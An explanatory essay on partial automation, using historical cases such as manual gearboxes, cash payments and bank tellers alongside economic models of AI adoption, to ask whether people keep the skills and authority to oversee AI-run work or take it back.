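# Partial Adoption of Automation and the Human Ability to Oversee and Take Back AI-Run Work

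## What is partial adoption, and what does human oversight require?

Partial adoption means that a technology does some, but not all, of the work it could do. Some technologies pass through this stage in a few years on the way to doing nearly all of that work, while others have stayed in it for decades, with people and machines doing the same kind of work at the same time. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many offices, and it could continue to do only part of it for a long time. Suppose that ten years from now an insurer has AI settle three quarters of its claims while people settle the rest. Can those people check the claims the AI settles? If the system breaks down, or the insurer stops trusting it, can they settle those claims themselves?

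Checking is part of oversight, which means watching an automated process, judging whether its results are right, and correcting or stopping it. Going back to settling claims by hand would be take-back, in which people resume a process that a machine had been running. Oversight capacity is whatever people need to do either of these: enough skill, staff, information, time and authority. The insurer might also keep a fallback, an older or simpler way of doing the work when the main one fails, such as paper forms and a list of retired claims handlers willing to come in.

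The insurer's case can be argued either way. Its remaining handlers settle claims every day, so they clearly haven't forgotten how, and a company with no human handlers would be far worse placed. But there may be too few of them, they may see only an unusual sort of claim, and being good at settling claims may not help them much in catching a machine's mistakes. Much depends on details that "a quarter" leaves out, starting with what it is a quarter of.

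### A quarter of what?

The insurer could count transactions and find that AI settles 75% of claims. If those are mostly small claims, such as cracked windscreens and lost luggage, AI might account for only 30% of the money paid out. A count of firms would record the insurer as one adopter, the same as a rival that uses AI to tidy up its letters. A count of the tasks in a claim (reading the form, checking the policy, looking for fraud, setting the sum) would give yet another share. Sales figures can also mislead for durable machines, because automation spreads much faster among new sales than among machines in use. If machines last twenty years and are replaced steadily, and every new one sold from today is automatic, only a quarter of those in use will be automatic after five years.

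Estimates of AI adoption vary widely between surveys. For late 2025, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared one survey in which 18% of US firms used AI, another in which 41% of workers used generative AI on the job, and a third in which the firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force. Allen attributes most of the spread to what each survey counts, because firms with 250 or more staff adopt the most and make up only 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. This cannot explain the whole gap, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the first of these surveys, run by the US Census Bureau, by employment and gets only 32%. The wording of the question also affects the result. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a US comparison in which 7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services and 17% reported using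 it in any business function. Wording can even reverse a ranking. The United States is ahead of Europe in surveys of workers but behind it in surveys of firms, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traces to the broader question in the European survey of firms.

The figure that matters for the insurer is the share of work that AI does, and none of these figures measures it. A worker who asks a chatbot for a synonym and a worker who has it write a whole report both count as users.

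### The curve and its ceiling

Adoption over time tends to trace an S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears its final level. The classic study is by the economist Zvi Griliches, on hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. It has nothing to do with automation, but the records are unusually good. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with the new seed in each of 31 states:

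P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share of work done with the new method in year t, b sets the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles. The new method takes over completely only if K = 1. If K = 0.75, a quarter of the work stays with the old method permanently. Growth in any year is bP(1 − P/K), so it depends on current adoption and how far that is below the ceiling. Growth peaks when P reaches half of K.

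Griliches estimated the ceiling, K, by eye, plotting the figures on special graph paper and trying different values until the points lay along a straight line. The resulting ceilings were 1.00 for Iowa, 0.60 for Mississippi and 0.53 for Louisiana. The fits were excellent, but the data already covered most of the rise.

Even so, the ceilings were not fixed. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, called the ceiling "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or better markets for corn would move it. By then adoption had levelled off at somewhere between 30% and 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, while in the South it was still climbing towards 70% or 80%. Hybrids covered 96.3% of US corn acreage in 1960, according to Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. Anyone who looked only at that national figure would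 have thought the takeover was complete and missed whole districts where farmers still planted the old seed.

A good fit also doesn't show why people switched. Griliches credited profit. Sutch argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936, and that government promotion and two droughts drove much of the early adoption. In the introduction to *R&D and Productivity* (1998), Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with a formula in which adoption depends only on time. K is best read as a summary of causes that the equation leaves out, so it changes when they do.

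It is harder to recognise a ceiling while living under it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows why. It models growth as the product of a constant rate, the current level and a damping term that shrinks towards zero as the curve nears its ceiling. Early data give a good estimate of the rate but very little information about the damping term. Curves can therefore match exactly up to the midpoint and then end at quite different levels. Curves can also have the same midpoint and ceiling, yet some reach the ceiling quickly while others take a very long time to approach it.

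Those creeping curves are the ones to worry about here, because they are hard to distinguish from a real ceiling. If the insurer's ceiling really is 75%, people will go on settling 25% of claims indefinitely. If there is no ceiling short of 100%, but the human share shrinks by 1% of itself each year, people will settle 23.8% of claims after five years and 22.6% after ten. An observer using a survey accurate to within two percentage points would need most of the decade to tell the two cases apart, and longer if somebody rewrote the question halfway through.

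Fitting a curve by computer does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of forecasting methods, reports that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisy data strengthen this bias. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. Anyone who hopes that automation will leave a permanent share of the work to people has particular reason to follow this advice, because the standard method is biased toward that outcome.

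It is therefore safer to define a plateau as something an observer can see, such as a period of years in which the automated share of the work barely changes. The claim that a plateau will last needs separate evidence about costs, rules or preferences.

### Who gets the practice

Two workplaces can automate the same share of their work and still have very different workers, depending on how people and machines divide the work. In side-by-side coexistence, some workplaces or workers do the whole job without the machine, while others leave it to the machine. For example, one taxi driver finds every address from memory while a colleague follows the phone's directions on every trip. In mixed coexistence, each worker does part of the job, or does it some of the time, and the machine does the rest. For example, a commuter drives the usual roads unaided but follows the phone's directions in a strange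 town.

If phones do three quarters of the navigating in a town with 100 drivers, the adoption figure is 75% whether the split is side by side or mixed. In a side-by-side split, 25 drivers navigate all day and 75 never do. In a mixed split, all 100 might navigate a quarter of the time.

The 25 will stay expert. The other 75 face skill decay, the loss of a skill they once had through lack of practice. Any who started the job with a phone face never-skilling instead, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. When the phones go down, the 25 experts are in their own cabs. They can fill in for the others only if somebody can reassign them, and even then they cannot make four times as many trips.

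Mixed coexistence spreads the practice more evenly, but which skills people retain depends on which quarter of the work they keep. The commuter hands over the trips that need navigating and practises only on roads that don't. An insurer could do the reverse by leaving the awkward claims to people, who would then stay good at those but lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. Keeping a quarter of the practice won't necessarily preserve a quarter of the skill, and how much it does preserve has to be measured.

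Real cases usually combine the two. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all of his corn acreage with hybrid seed at first, so for some years many farms grew both kinds, next door to farms that grew only the old one. AI use at work looks similar. In the survey behind the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in most occupations some workers use AI but most do not, which is the side-by-side pattern. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everyone uses it, but for different parts of the job.

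### What an overseer has to be able to do

Keeping humans in practice means maintaining at least five skills: noticing a fault, judging an output, stopping the process, running it by hand, and training others to run it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed, and its hospital example helps distinguish these skills. In the example, an AI tool reads head scans, marks suspected bleeding and gives each scan a probability, and radiologists use the results.

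Noticing a fault means picking a few odd signs out of many normal ones. The tool doesn't flag a bleed it misses, so a radiologist will catch it only by looking at scans the tool passed over. Some faults don't show in any single scan. If the tool goes from missing one bleed in thirty to missing one in ten, only someone who tallies the results over several weeks will find out. That takes patience and some statistics, and even someone excellent at reading scans may lack both.

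Judging an output comes later, once somebody has singled out a case. Deciding whether a case is a bleed, for example, takes medical knowledge and a willingness to disagree with the machine, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Judging can be easier than doing (many people who cannot cook can tell that a soup is too salty), but for some work the only real check is to redo all of it.

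Stopping the process doesn't require much knowledge of radiology. The person has to know what else in the hospital depends on the tool, whether to switch it off altogether or only for certain patients, and what will happen to the queue of scans in the next hour. Above all, the person needs permission to stop it. In the hospital example, a radiologist can override one report, but the clinical lead suspends the tool and a committee restricts it to certain groups of patients.

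Running the process by hand means reading every scan from scratch, at full pace, for a whole shift, and deciding which patient comes first. Someone who has spent years confirming or rejecting the tool's suggestions has practised a different task. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of oversight: handover, where people take over when the AI fails; error detection; and synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. Ranking handover as the least demanding makes sense while staff can still do the job, but it may well become the most demanding of the three once they cannot.

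Skill is not enough for any of this. Even an expert who must sign off 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each, and a reviewer who sees the tool's score but not the scan cannot check one against the other. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same needs (competence, time, information and authority). It adds that people should be able to carry on the work while the system is down, a need that checklists for reviewers easily miss.

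The loss of the ability to train others takes longest to show. A teacher has to explain what an expert does without thinking, and needs cases to teach with, starting with easy ones. Wu and colleagues point out that the tasks best suited to AI are high in volume, follow set procedures and are simple to check, and that juniors build their judgement on these same tasks. They write that competence "does not persist automatically". A hospital could therefore have everything oversight requires on the day it installs the tool, change none of its procedures, and still find twenty years later that nobody can review the scans properly, because the radiologists who learned to read them unaided have retired.

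## Did automation really stop part way in gearboxes, cash and bank branches?

Manual gearboxes, cash and bank branches all lasted for decades after machines could do the same work. Automation may have stopped part way in these cases, or the old methods may have been slowly disappearing. We can only distinguish the two with figures from different dates.

### Manual gearboxes

A driver with a manual gearbox changes gear by pressing a clutch pedal and moving a lever, while an automatic gearbox changes gear by itself. Drivers have long been able to choose between the two. *Numbers Don't Lie* (Munoz, 2025) dates the first mass-produced automatic, from General Motors, to 1939.

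The best American figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency, which has collected data on new light vehicles since 1975. Manuals made up 34.6% of new vehicles in model year 1980, 22.2% in 1990, 9.7% in 2000, 3.8% in 2010 and 0.9% in 2024 (EPA, 2026). Their share has been below 1% since 2021, and manufacturers' projections for 2025 imply 0.6%. The agency's data before 1980 are incomplete, so 1980 may not have been the peak.

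Manuals lost 8.1 percentage points of market share between 1980 and 1985, 4.3 points in each of the next two five-year periods, and 8.2 points between 1995 and 2000. The slowdown could easily have led someone studying the figures in 1995, when the share was 17.9%, to conclude that manuals were settling at around 15% of the market. The share did not level off until 2010, and it then stayed between 3.2% and 3.8% through 2013.

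So automatic gearboxes took over in America rather than reaching a plateau, although very slowly by the standards of the car industry. EPA followed seven other technologies, including fuel injection, and found that they took about 15 to 20 years on average to reach their greatest share of new cars. One of the seven, front-wheel drive, did reach a plateau, although it isn't a form of automation. Its share of new vehicles was 64% in 1990 and 63% in 2009, and was never below 53% in the five-yearly figures between. By 2024 it had dropped to 29%, so a plateau of about twenty years did not guarantee that the share would hold for the next fifteen.

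These are shares of new vehicles, and the share on the road changes more slowly. If vehicles last twenty years and sales are steady, about 22% of American vehicles in use in 2000 would have been manual. A larger share of people would have known how to drive one.

Automation did plateau in Europe, but at a low level. In 2001, 62 years after General Motors launched its automatic, manuals still made up 91% of car registrations in the five largest European markets, according to Munoz of the car-data firm JATO Dynamics. By 2024 their share was 29%. It fell from 83% to 18% in Germany and from 98% to 48% in Italy, with the United Kingdom, France and Spain in between. Expensive cars changed first. Automatics made up 31% of premium-brand sales in 2001 and 97% in 2024, compared with 5% and 63% for mainstream brands.

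The 2001 figures may be unreliable. Munoz also puts the manual share in the United States that year at 28%, about three times what EPA found for 2000 using manufacturers' official filings. The European figures could contain an error of that size too. Even so, the manual share in Europe almost certainly fell. Motor1's *Manual transmission*, an earlier article on JATO's data, reports that 32% of new cars in Europe had a manual gearbox, compared with almost all of them in 2000. Neither article gives figures for the years between, so it is unclear whether the European share fell steadily or stayed high for a decade and then dropped sharply.

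Munoz attributes the change to cheaper automatics and heavier city traffic. Automatics also improved. Older ones used more fuel than manuals, partly because they had fewer gears, but in the United States automatics overtook manuals in average number of gears in 2012. The long European plateau thus depended on the price and faults of earlier automatics.

Some buyers still choose a manual. Motor1's *We Asked Every Automaker How Many Customers Went For Manuals In 2025* gives the share of American buyers who did so for each model. It was 90% for the Subaru BRZ, 88% for the Lotus Emira and about 70% for the Mazda MX-5, all sports cars, but only about 1% for the Toyota Tacoma pickup. The MX-5 figure was around 60% in 2023, so enthusiasm may be growing. As with AI adoption, the share depends heavily on which buyers are counted. Among buyers of Porsche 911 versions offered with a manual, 83% chose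 one, but manuals were only 15% of all 911 sales.

These high shares are compatible with a national figure below 1% because few people buy such cars. Manual and automatic gearboxes still exist side by side, but the shares also show that in the United States the group that still practises changing gear by hand has shrunk to a small number of enthusiasts. Drivers who learned only on automatics would have to learn to use a manual from scratch. Electric cars may eventually remove the choice, since most have a single gear.

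### Cash

A card payment automates the counting, change-giving and record-keeping that the shopper and cashier do in a cash sale. In the United States, cash has declined much faster than manual gearboxes did. *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026) reports on a Federal Reserve survey in which a representative sample of Americans, 6,079 of them in 2025, record every payment they make over three days in October. Cash fell from about a third of payments in 2016 to 14% in 2025, a drop that took manual gearboxes around seventeen years.

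Cash's share of payments was already falling slowly before the COVID-19 pandemic, dropped during it, and then seemed to level off. The average American made 6.75 of 48.2 monthly payments in cash in 2024, and 6.48 of 47.3 in 2025. Rounded to whole numbers, this looks like a fall from seven payments to six, which exaggerates the change. Cash went from 14.0% of all payments to 13.7%, and O'Brien and Phelps caution that changes this small may be ordinary fluctuation.

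Some of the earlier fall in cash's share of payments came from a change in where people shop. Nobody can pay cash on a website, and people now make 37% of their payments remotely, so the share would have dropped even if everyone had kept paying the same way in shops. But people also changed their habits in shops. They make about as many in-person payments under $25 as they did between 2017 and 2019, at 17 a month, but the number they make in cash has fallen by nearly half. Those small purchases account for most cash use, since five out of six cash payments are for less than $25.

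O'Brien and Phelps interpret the recent figures as support for a "floor" under cash use. They reason that if even a pandemic did not push people into giving up cash, later changes will probably be slow. That argument is about the speed of decline, while "floor" suggests a limit to it. They acknowledge in a footnote that the floor may sink over time. If the cash share kept shrinking at the pace of the past year, it would be about 11% in 2035, yet it would look flat in any single year before then. The part of the Federal Reserve that published the report also supplies banks with notes and coins, so it has some interest in concluding that cash will last.

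The ages of cash users are a reason to doubt the floor. In 2016 cash made up about a third of payments in every age group. By 2025 it made up 19% for people aged 55 and over, 10% for those aged 25 to 54, and 6% for those under 25. If people took up cash as they got older, the same gap should have existed in 2016. It is more likely that younger people have dropped cash faster. If so, its share will keep falling as they replace older people, even if nobody changes their habits again. Under-25s made three fewer cash payments a month in 2025 than in 2024, the largest fall for any age group since the pandemic, although a change that large in one age group may be partly noise.

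Cash still coexists with electronic payment, and nearly everyone is familiar with it. More than 80% of Americans had used cash in the previous 30 days, compared with 71% for credit cards and 67% for debit cards. About 70% of in-person cash payments came from people who prefer to pay some other way. Three quarters of consumers carried cash, and 45% kept some elsewhere for savings or emergencies, with average holdings of $364 across all consumers.

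That makes it much easier to go back to cash than to manual gearboxes. If the card network failed, most American shoppers would know how to pay in cash and would have some notes in their pockets. Paying in cash takes little skill, but it also requires shops to have tills with change in them and banks to have machines stocked with notes. A country can lose this equipment while its people still remember how to use cash. Sweden, where cash has become rare, now has to make an effort to keep it usable.

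Cash use in the United States is better described as a steep decline followed by a pause than as a plateau. The pause may last, but it has been too short to tell.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The cash machine is the best-known case of automation that seemed certain to replace workers but did not. In 1969, a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island became the first American bank branch to install one, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015). The country had about 100,000 cash machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015.

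Customers were wary of ATMs at first. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, describes how Citibank spent $50 million on them in 1977, but most customers at one branch in Queens kept queuing for a teller. The machines soon prevailed because a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at an ATM, compared with $1.07 at the counter, and ATMs worked all night.

Yet the number of tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. The economist James Bessen made the case famous in his book *Learning by Doing* (2015). As Oks retells it, ATMs cut the number of tellers in a branch from 21 to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

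The figures behind this explanation don't fully account for the national teller count. Oks quotes a paper by another economist, David Autor, who found that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004 while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. If tellers per branch fall by a third, the number of branches has to grow by half to keep the total number of tellers level. Growth of 40% would leave about 7% fewer tellers. Autor's figures are minimums and cover only urban branches for part of the period, so they don't contradict the national count. Besides cheaper branches, Autor credits the expansion to deregulation that let banks open more of them, which would presumably have created some teller jobs even without the machines.

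Teller numbers alone also don't show that automation stopped part way, because they count jobs, and a job can survive while machines take over most of its tasks. The number of tellers grew even as cash machines spread from 31 per million Americans in 1975 to 1,135 per million in 2000, but the mix of tasks in the job changed.

The difference matters to anyone relying on those workers to take over when the machines fail. By the early 2000s banks employed more tellers than ever, but a typical branch had about a third fewer people to hand out money if the machines broke down, and those tellers had been spending more of their day on sales. The loss was mild because tellers still handled cash and a new one needed only about a month of training, so a bank could have rebuilt the skill quickly. In an occupation that takes ten years to learn, people could miss the same kind of loss because headcount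 stayed steady, and the skill would be much harder to restore.

### Phones and the branch

The growth in teller jobs ended around 2010. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, about half the 2010 number. The figure of about 600,000 for 2010 comes from a different count and cannot be compared with these. Politicians have got the story wrong in both directions. In 2011 President Obama used cash machines as an example of technology displacing workers, although teller numbers had been growing for forty years. More recently Vice President Vance said that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was invented, which had been untrue for years.

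Oks blames the smartphone. The cash machine took over tasks inside the branch, but banking apps removed most of the reasons to visit one, and tellers have no work without customers. The number of commercial bank branches per head peaked in 2009, two years after Apple introduced the iPhone, and has since fallen by nearly 30%. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

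The argument that digital banking caused the decline in teller jobs relies mostly on timing. The decline began in 2010, well after cash machines had reached saturation, so they are an unlikely cause. The financial crisis doesn't fit well either, since there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007. Geography offers some support too, since branches closed mostly in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first.

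Mergers probably played a part as well. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, counts branches every June. In 2019 it counted more than 86,000 branches belonging to 5,300 institutions, according to regreport.info's *Agency updates, with mid-year numbers, annual summary of deposits* (2019). FDIC (2025) lists more than 76,000 branches belonging to just over 4,400 institutions. The number of institutions fell by about 17% and the number of branches by about 12%. When two banks with branches on the same street merge, they have a reason to close one of them even if no customers use smartphones. Oks is probably right about the main cause, but the share of closures due to phones is unknown.

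The number of bank branches has recently begun to rise. Net closures were 960 in the first quarter of 2022 and still 439 in the third quarter of 2024, according to Dela Cruz and Shah (2024). The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an American group that tracks access to banking, found a net gain of 71 branches in the last quarter of 2025 and 50 in the first quarter of 2026 (*After 15 years of bank closures, new branches are having a resurgence*, 2026). In the quarter to June 2026, NCRC counted 261 openings and 248 closings, a gain of 13 (*Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)*, 2026). In the trade press, Place's *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight quarters* (2026) called this the first sustained rise in 17 years.

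The rise is very small. The three gains add up to 134 branches, while the country lost roughly 10,000 between 2019 and 2025. At this pace, replacing them would take more than fifty years. Each gain was smaller than the one before, and banks often file their records late, so a revision could easily erase the last gain of 13.

The branches banks are opening differ from the ones they closed. Branch numbers are growing in the Southeast, the Southwest and the Rocky Mountain states, while New York and other old banking centres keep losing branches. Florida and Texas account for about half of the combined gain in the Southeast and Southwest. Branches inside supermarkets and other shops are disappearing everywhere, with 19 openings and 96 closings over five quarters. NCRC cites trade-press reports that these branches served quick, routine transactions, which people now do on their phones, and that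 customers who still visit a branch want somewhere private to talk. If so, banks could add branches without adding many staff who handle cash and cheques all day.

In August 2026, Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, still used the story as a guide to AI, describing AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". The comparison is less reassuring than it may sound, because that phase ended. Tellers worked alongside cash machines for forty years, but then a different machine made the counter unnecessary. That change also made it harder for people to take the work back. When a cash machine breaks down, a nearby teller can do its work, but when a banking app fails in a town whose last branch has closed, there is no local teller to take over.

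### How the cases compare

Of these cases, only European gearboxes up to 2001 clearly show a plateau, and automation had barely begun there. The others declined at different speeds, in the tellers' case after a long period of growth. The stable periods gave little warning of decline. European manuals in 2001 and American tellers in 2010 had each withstood competition from a machine for about forty years or more, and each then lost half or more of their number or share within a little over two decades.

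| Case | Peak | Latest level | Length of coexistence | Type of coexistence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual gearboxes, US | 34.6% of new vehicles in 1980 (earliest reliable figure) | 0.9% in 2024 | Over 80 years | Side by side | Slow decline, almost complete |
| Manual gearboxes, five largest European markets | 91% of registrations in 2001 (earliest figure) | 29% in 2024 | Over 80 years since the first mass-produced automatic | Side by side | Plateau with few automatics, then steep decline |
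| Cash, US | About a third of payments in 2016 (earliest comparable figure) | 14% in 2025 | Decades, with comparable figures for nine years | Mixed | Steep decline, then a pause too short to call a plateau |
| Bank tellers, US | About 600,000 around 2010 | 164,000 full-time in 2022, half the full-time number in 2010 | Over 50 years with cash machines | Mixed | Growth, then steep decline |
| Bank branches, US | 2009, measured per head | More than 76,000 in June 2025 | About 15 years with mobile banking | Mixed | Decline, then a very small reversal |

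## Why does automation stop part way, and what sets it going again?

A plateau in automation lasts only as long as its cause. European drivers, for example, kept manual gearboxes for decades while automatics were expensive and used more fuel, and most switched once that changed. Some causes fade by themselves as technology gets cheaper, while others last until somebody decides to remove them. Of the causes that apply to AI, economists have studied the cost of accuracy in the most detail.

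### The cost of accuracy

An AI system is often cheap to make fairly accurate but very expensive to make nearly perfect. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, used this difference in cost to work out how much of a task a company would automate if it wanted to spend as little as possible. They studied computer vision, in which software classifies images, for example to spot cracked parts on a production line. A company can leave the task to people, have AI do all of it, or have AI do part of it and pay people to finish.

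Scaling laws describe how an AI system's errors fall as developers add training data, training steps and model size. Each addition helps less than the one before, so further gains in accuracy get more expensive. Li and colleagues measured this by adapting an existing image model to new tasks in 80 set-ups, from telling two kinds of object apart to telling 500 apart. They estimate that a small training run for a task with two kinds of object would replace 80.4% of the human work, and that a run with four times the data and a hundred times the computation would replace 91.1%. For a task with 500 kinds, they estimate that the same increase would raise the share from 35.1% to 75.1%.

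These percentages depend on a way of converting accuracy into human work. Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that roughly counts the yes-or-no questions someone must answer to reach a conclusion. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image. H_AI is what remains after the AI has classified it, with a penalty for confident mistakes. H_req is what remains when a worker does the job to the usual standard, which is rarely zero because workers make mistakes too. The share of human work that the AI replaces is

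r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

An inspector who must sort parts into eight equally common types without mistakes needs three yes-or-no questions per part, since each question halves the possibilities. If AI narrows the eight types down to two, the inspector has one question left, so the AI has replaced two thirds of the work. If the AI meets the required standard alone, r, the share of work replaced, is 1 and the task is fully automated.

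The formula assumes that human time is proportional to uncertainty. Psychologists have found that people take longer to choose when there is more uncertainty, but much of that evidence comes from quick choices in a laboratory. The formula also assumes that the inspector starts from the AI's shortlist, and it leaves out the time needed to check that list. An inspector who has to make sure that the right type is on the list may end up sorting the part from scratch, in which case the AI saves very little time.

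To apply the model to real jobs, Li and colleagues took 420 tasks with a visual component from a US government database of occupations. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the work how often employees make mistakes at each task. The respondents came from an online panel and gave about ten answers per task, so the required accuracy for any single task is a rough estimate. The estimated engineering cost, about $3.5 million over a system's five-year life, is also uncertain because it is based on one IBM project that involved forecasting rather than images.

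If each firm has to develop its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for this visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate none of it. Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* reports an earlier estimate of 23% by much the same group. Neither figure is precise, given the difference between them, but under both, people would still do most of the work.

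### Small firms and hard tasks

Most firms don't automate because they are too small. Stackpole describes a bakery whose five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year, so about fifty such bakeries would have to share a system for five years just to cover $3.5 million in engineering costs.

This sort of coexistence preserves skill best, because bakers at a great many bakeries still do every check themselves. But they keep the work only because no one has offered them a cheap system, and that could change without any advance in AI.

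Users also differ in how difficult their work is. Li and colleagues compare airport security screeners, who mostly sort images into a few categories, with zoologists, who may have to choose among 260 species. If all the firms in an industry group could share a system, automating nearly all of the screeners' visual work would be worthwhile. For zoologists, AI would do about 72% of the work of identifying animals but only 12% of the work of estimating wild populations.

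Automating visual tasks would leave the screeners with about three quarters of their work, since those tasks take up only 24% of their time. But they would hardly ever judge an image of a bag, so after a few years they might be no better at it than untrained people.

### What happens when firms share the cost

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why sharing matters so much. Let x be the share of a task left to people. Suppose the AI costs c/x, so that its cost doubles every time the human share halves, and labour costs Wx, where W is the cost of having people do everything. The total is

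C(x) = c/x + Wx

Total cost is lowest when cutting the human share slightly further would save as much in wages as it would add in AI costs. That happens when W = c/x², so the cheapest human share is x = √(c/W).

With W = $100,000 and c = $1,000, people keep 10% of the work, and the firm spends $10,000 on AI and $10,000 on labour. Cutting the human share to 5% would save $5,000 in wages but add $10,000 to the cost of the AI. If 100 such firms share one system, c falls to $10 for each of them, people keep 1% of the work, and each firm's total cost falls from $20,000 to $2,000. If W pays one worker for a year of about 2,000 hours, the time people spend on the task at each firm falls from 200 hours a year to 20.

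Automation is partial in both cases, but 20 hours a year is unlikely to keep anyone expert. The example's assumptions also favour keeping people involved, because the AI's cost becomes infinite as people's share of the work approaches zero. Real tasks rarely require perfection. In the model by Li and colleagues, AI only has to match the accuracy of the workers it replaces, so full automation is possible at a finite cost.

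Their results for shared systems reflect this. If firms share systems within each industry group, the share of pay worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. Sharing them across the whole economy raises it to 99.6%, of which 95.8 percentage points come from full automation. Where partial automation remains the cheapest choice for an industry group, AI does 93.4% of the visual work on average.

Partial automation accounts for over three quarters of the pay saved when firms build their own systems, but only about 4% when the whole economy shares one system. The paper's conclusion that partial automation is "often the economically rational long-run outcome" is right for the first case but hard to reconcile with the second. The long run will probably look more like the second, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell access to general-purpose models to any firm. Li and colleagues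 acknowledge this, though they add that such services for particular industries are mostly not yet available.

However, sharing across the whole economy is an upper bound, because firms may refuse to pool their data and the same task can differ between workplaces. AI models for radiology can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of a magazine article. Each hospital might have to pay for its own adjustments, which would raise c again. The visual tasks worth automating in the model also make up less than 4% of all US pay. The conclusion about partial automation may well hold for whole jobs, but it is weak for the individual tasks the paper studied.

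### Better AI and the slow tail

Costs can also fall without sharing. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing drops by about 18% a year. If c fell at that pace, the human share in the example would fall from 10% to 1% in 23 years. Sharing between 100 firms would bring the same drop at once.

AI is also becoming more accurate. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade language models' answers to thousands of written work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models produced work usable without edits about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 and could be nearly perfect at them by 2035.

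When the failure rate halves at a steady pace, each halving frees less labour than the last. Going from 30% failures to 15% saves far more work than going from 4% to 2%, though both take equally long. Mertens and colleagues also gave the models all the information they needed. In a real office, someone has to connect the AI to the firm's files and procedures, which may cost a small firm more than the work is worth.

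People could therefore keep the last part of the work for a long time even if nothing permanently limits automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that improve AI at that task. When automation heads towards completion in the model, the human share of tasks shrinks as a power law of time. If the share halved each time the elapsed time doubled, for example, people who had 10% of the tasks after ten years would have 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. AI could do the remaining tasks, but people would be cheaper.

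In the model, automation can also stop permanently if one task's output easily substitutes for another's and more data keep improving AI's performance. The economy then does more and more of what AI already does well, and too little of the rest to train AI on it. But if data from each task also help with related tasks, directly or through a chain of others, automation always becomes complete in the end. Skills carry over between tasks to some extent in current AI systems, so a permanent limit of this kind looks doubtful. Even the slow tail of automation depends on the assumption that the supply of machines stays fixed.

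The automation of physical work may have a firmer limit. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people go on doing an essential physical task forever if replacing them would take more computing power than will ever be available. That condition is hard to meet, and it does not apply to non-physical work such as settling insurance claims.

### When cheaper services create more work

Automation can also leave people with plenty to do by making a service cheaper, as cash machines did for bank branches. How much work remains depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If AI does half the work on each claim, the number of claims has to double to keep the same number of people busy. If AI does 90%, the number has to rise tenfold, which is hard to imagine for most services.

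*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market with AI workers. AI ends up doing about a third of the work whether demand responds weakly or strongly, but unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points in the version with the weakest response and by less than one point in the two versions with the strongest.

*Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries to show that automation at first created jobs, because people bought much more as prices fell. Once they had about as much as they wanted, further automation reduced employment.

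Radiology is a popular example of automation creating demand for people, but the evidence is mixed. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is a shortage, according to an economist quoted by Fortune (2026). But an ageing population and wider insurance cover raised demand for health care generally. Only 48% of radiologists use AI, and reading images takes only 36% of their time. Radiologists may be doing well mainly because AI has so far changed little of their work.

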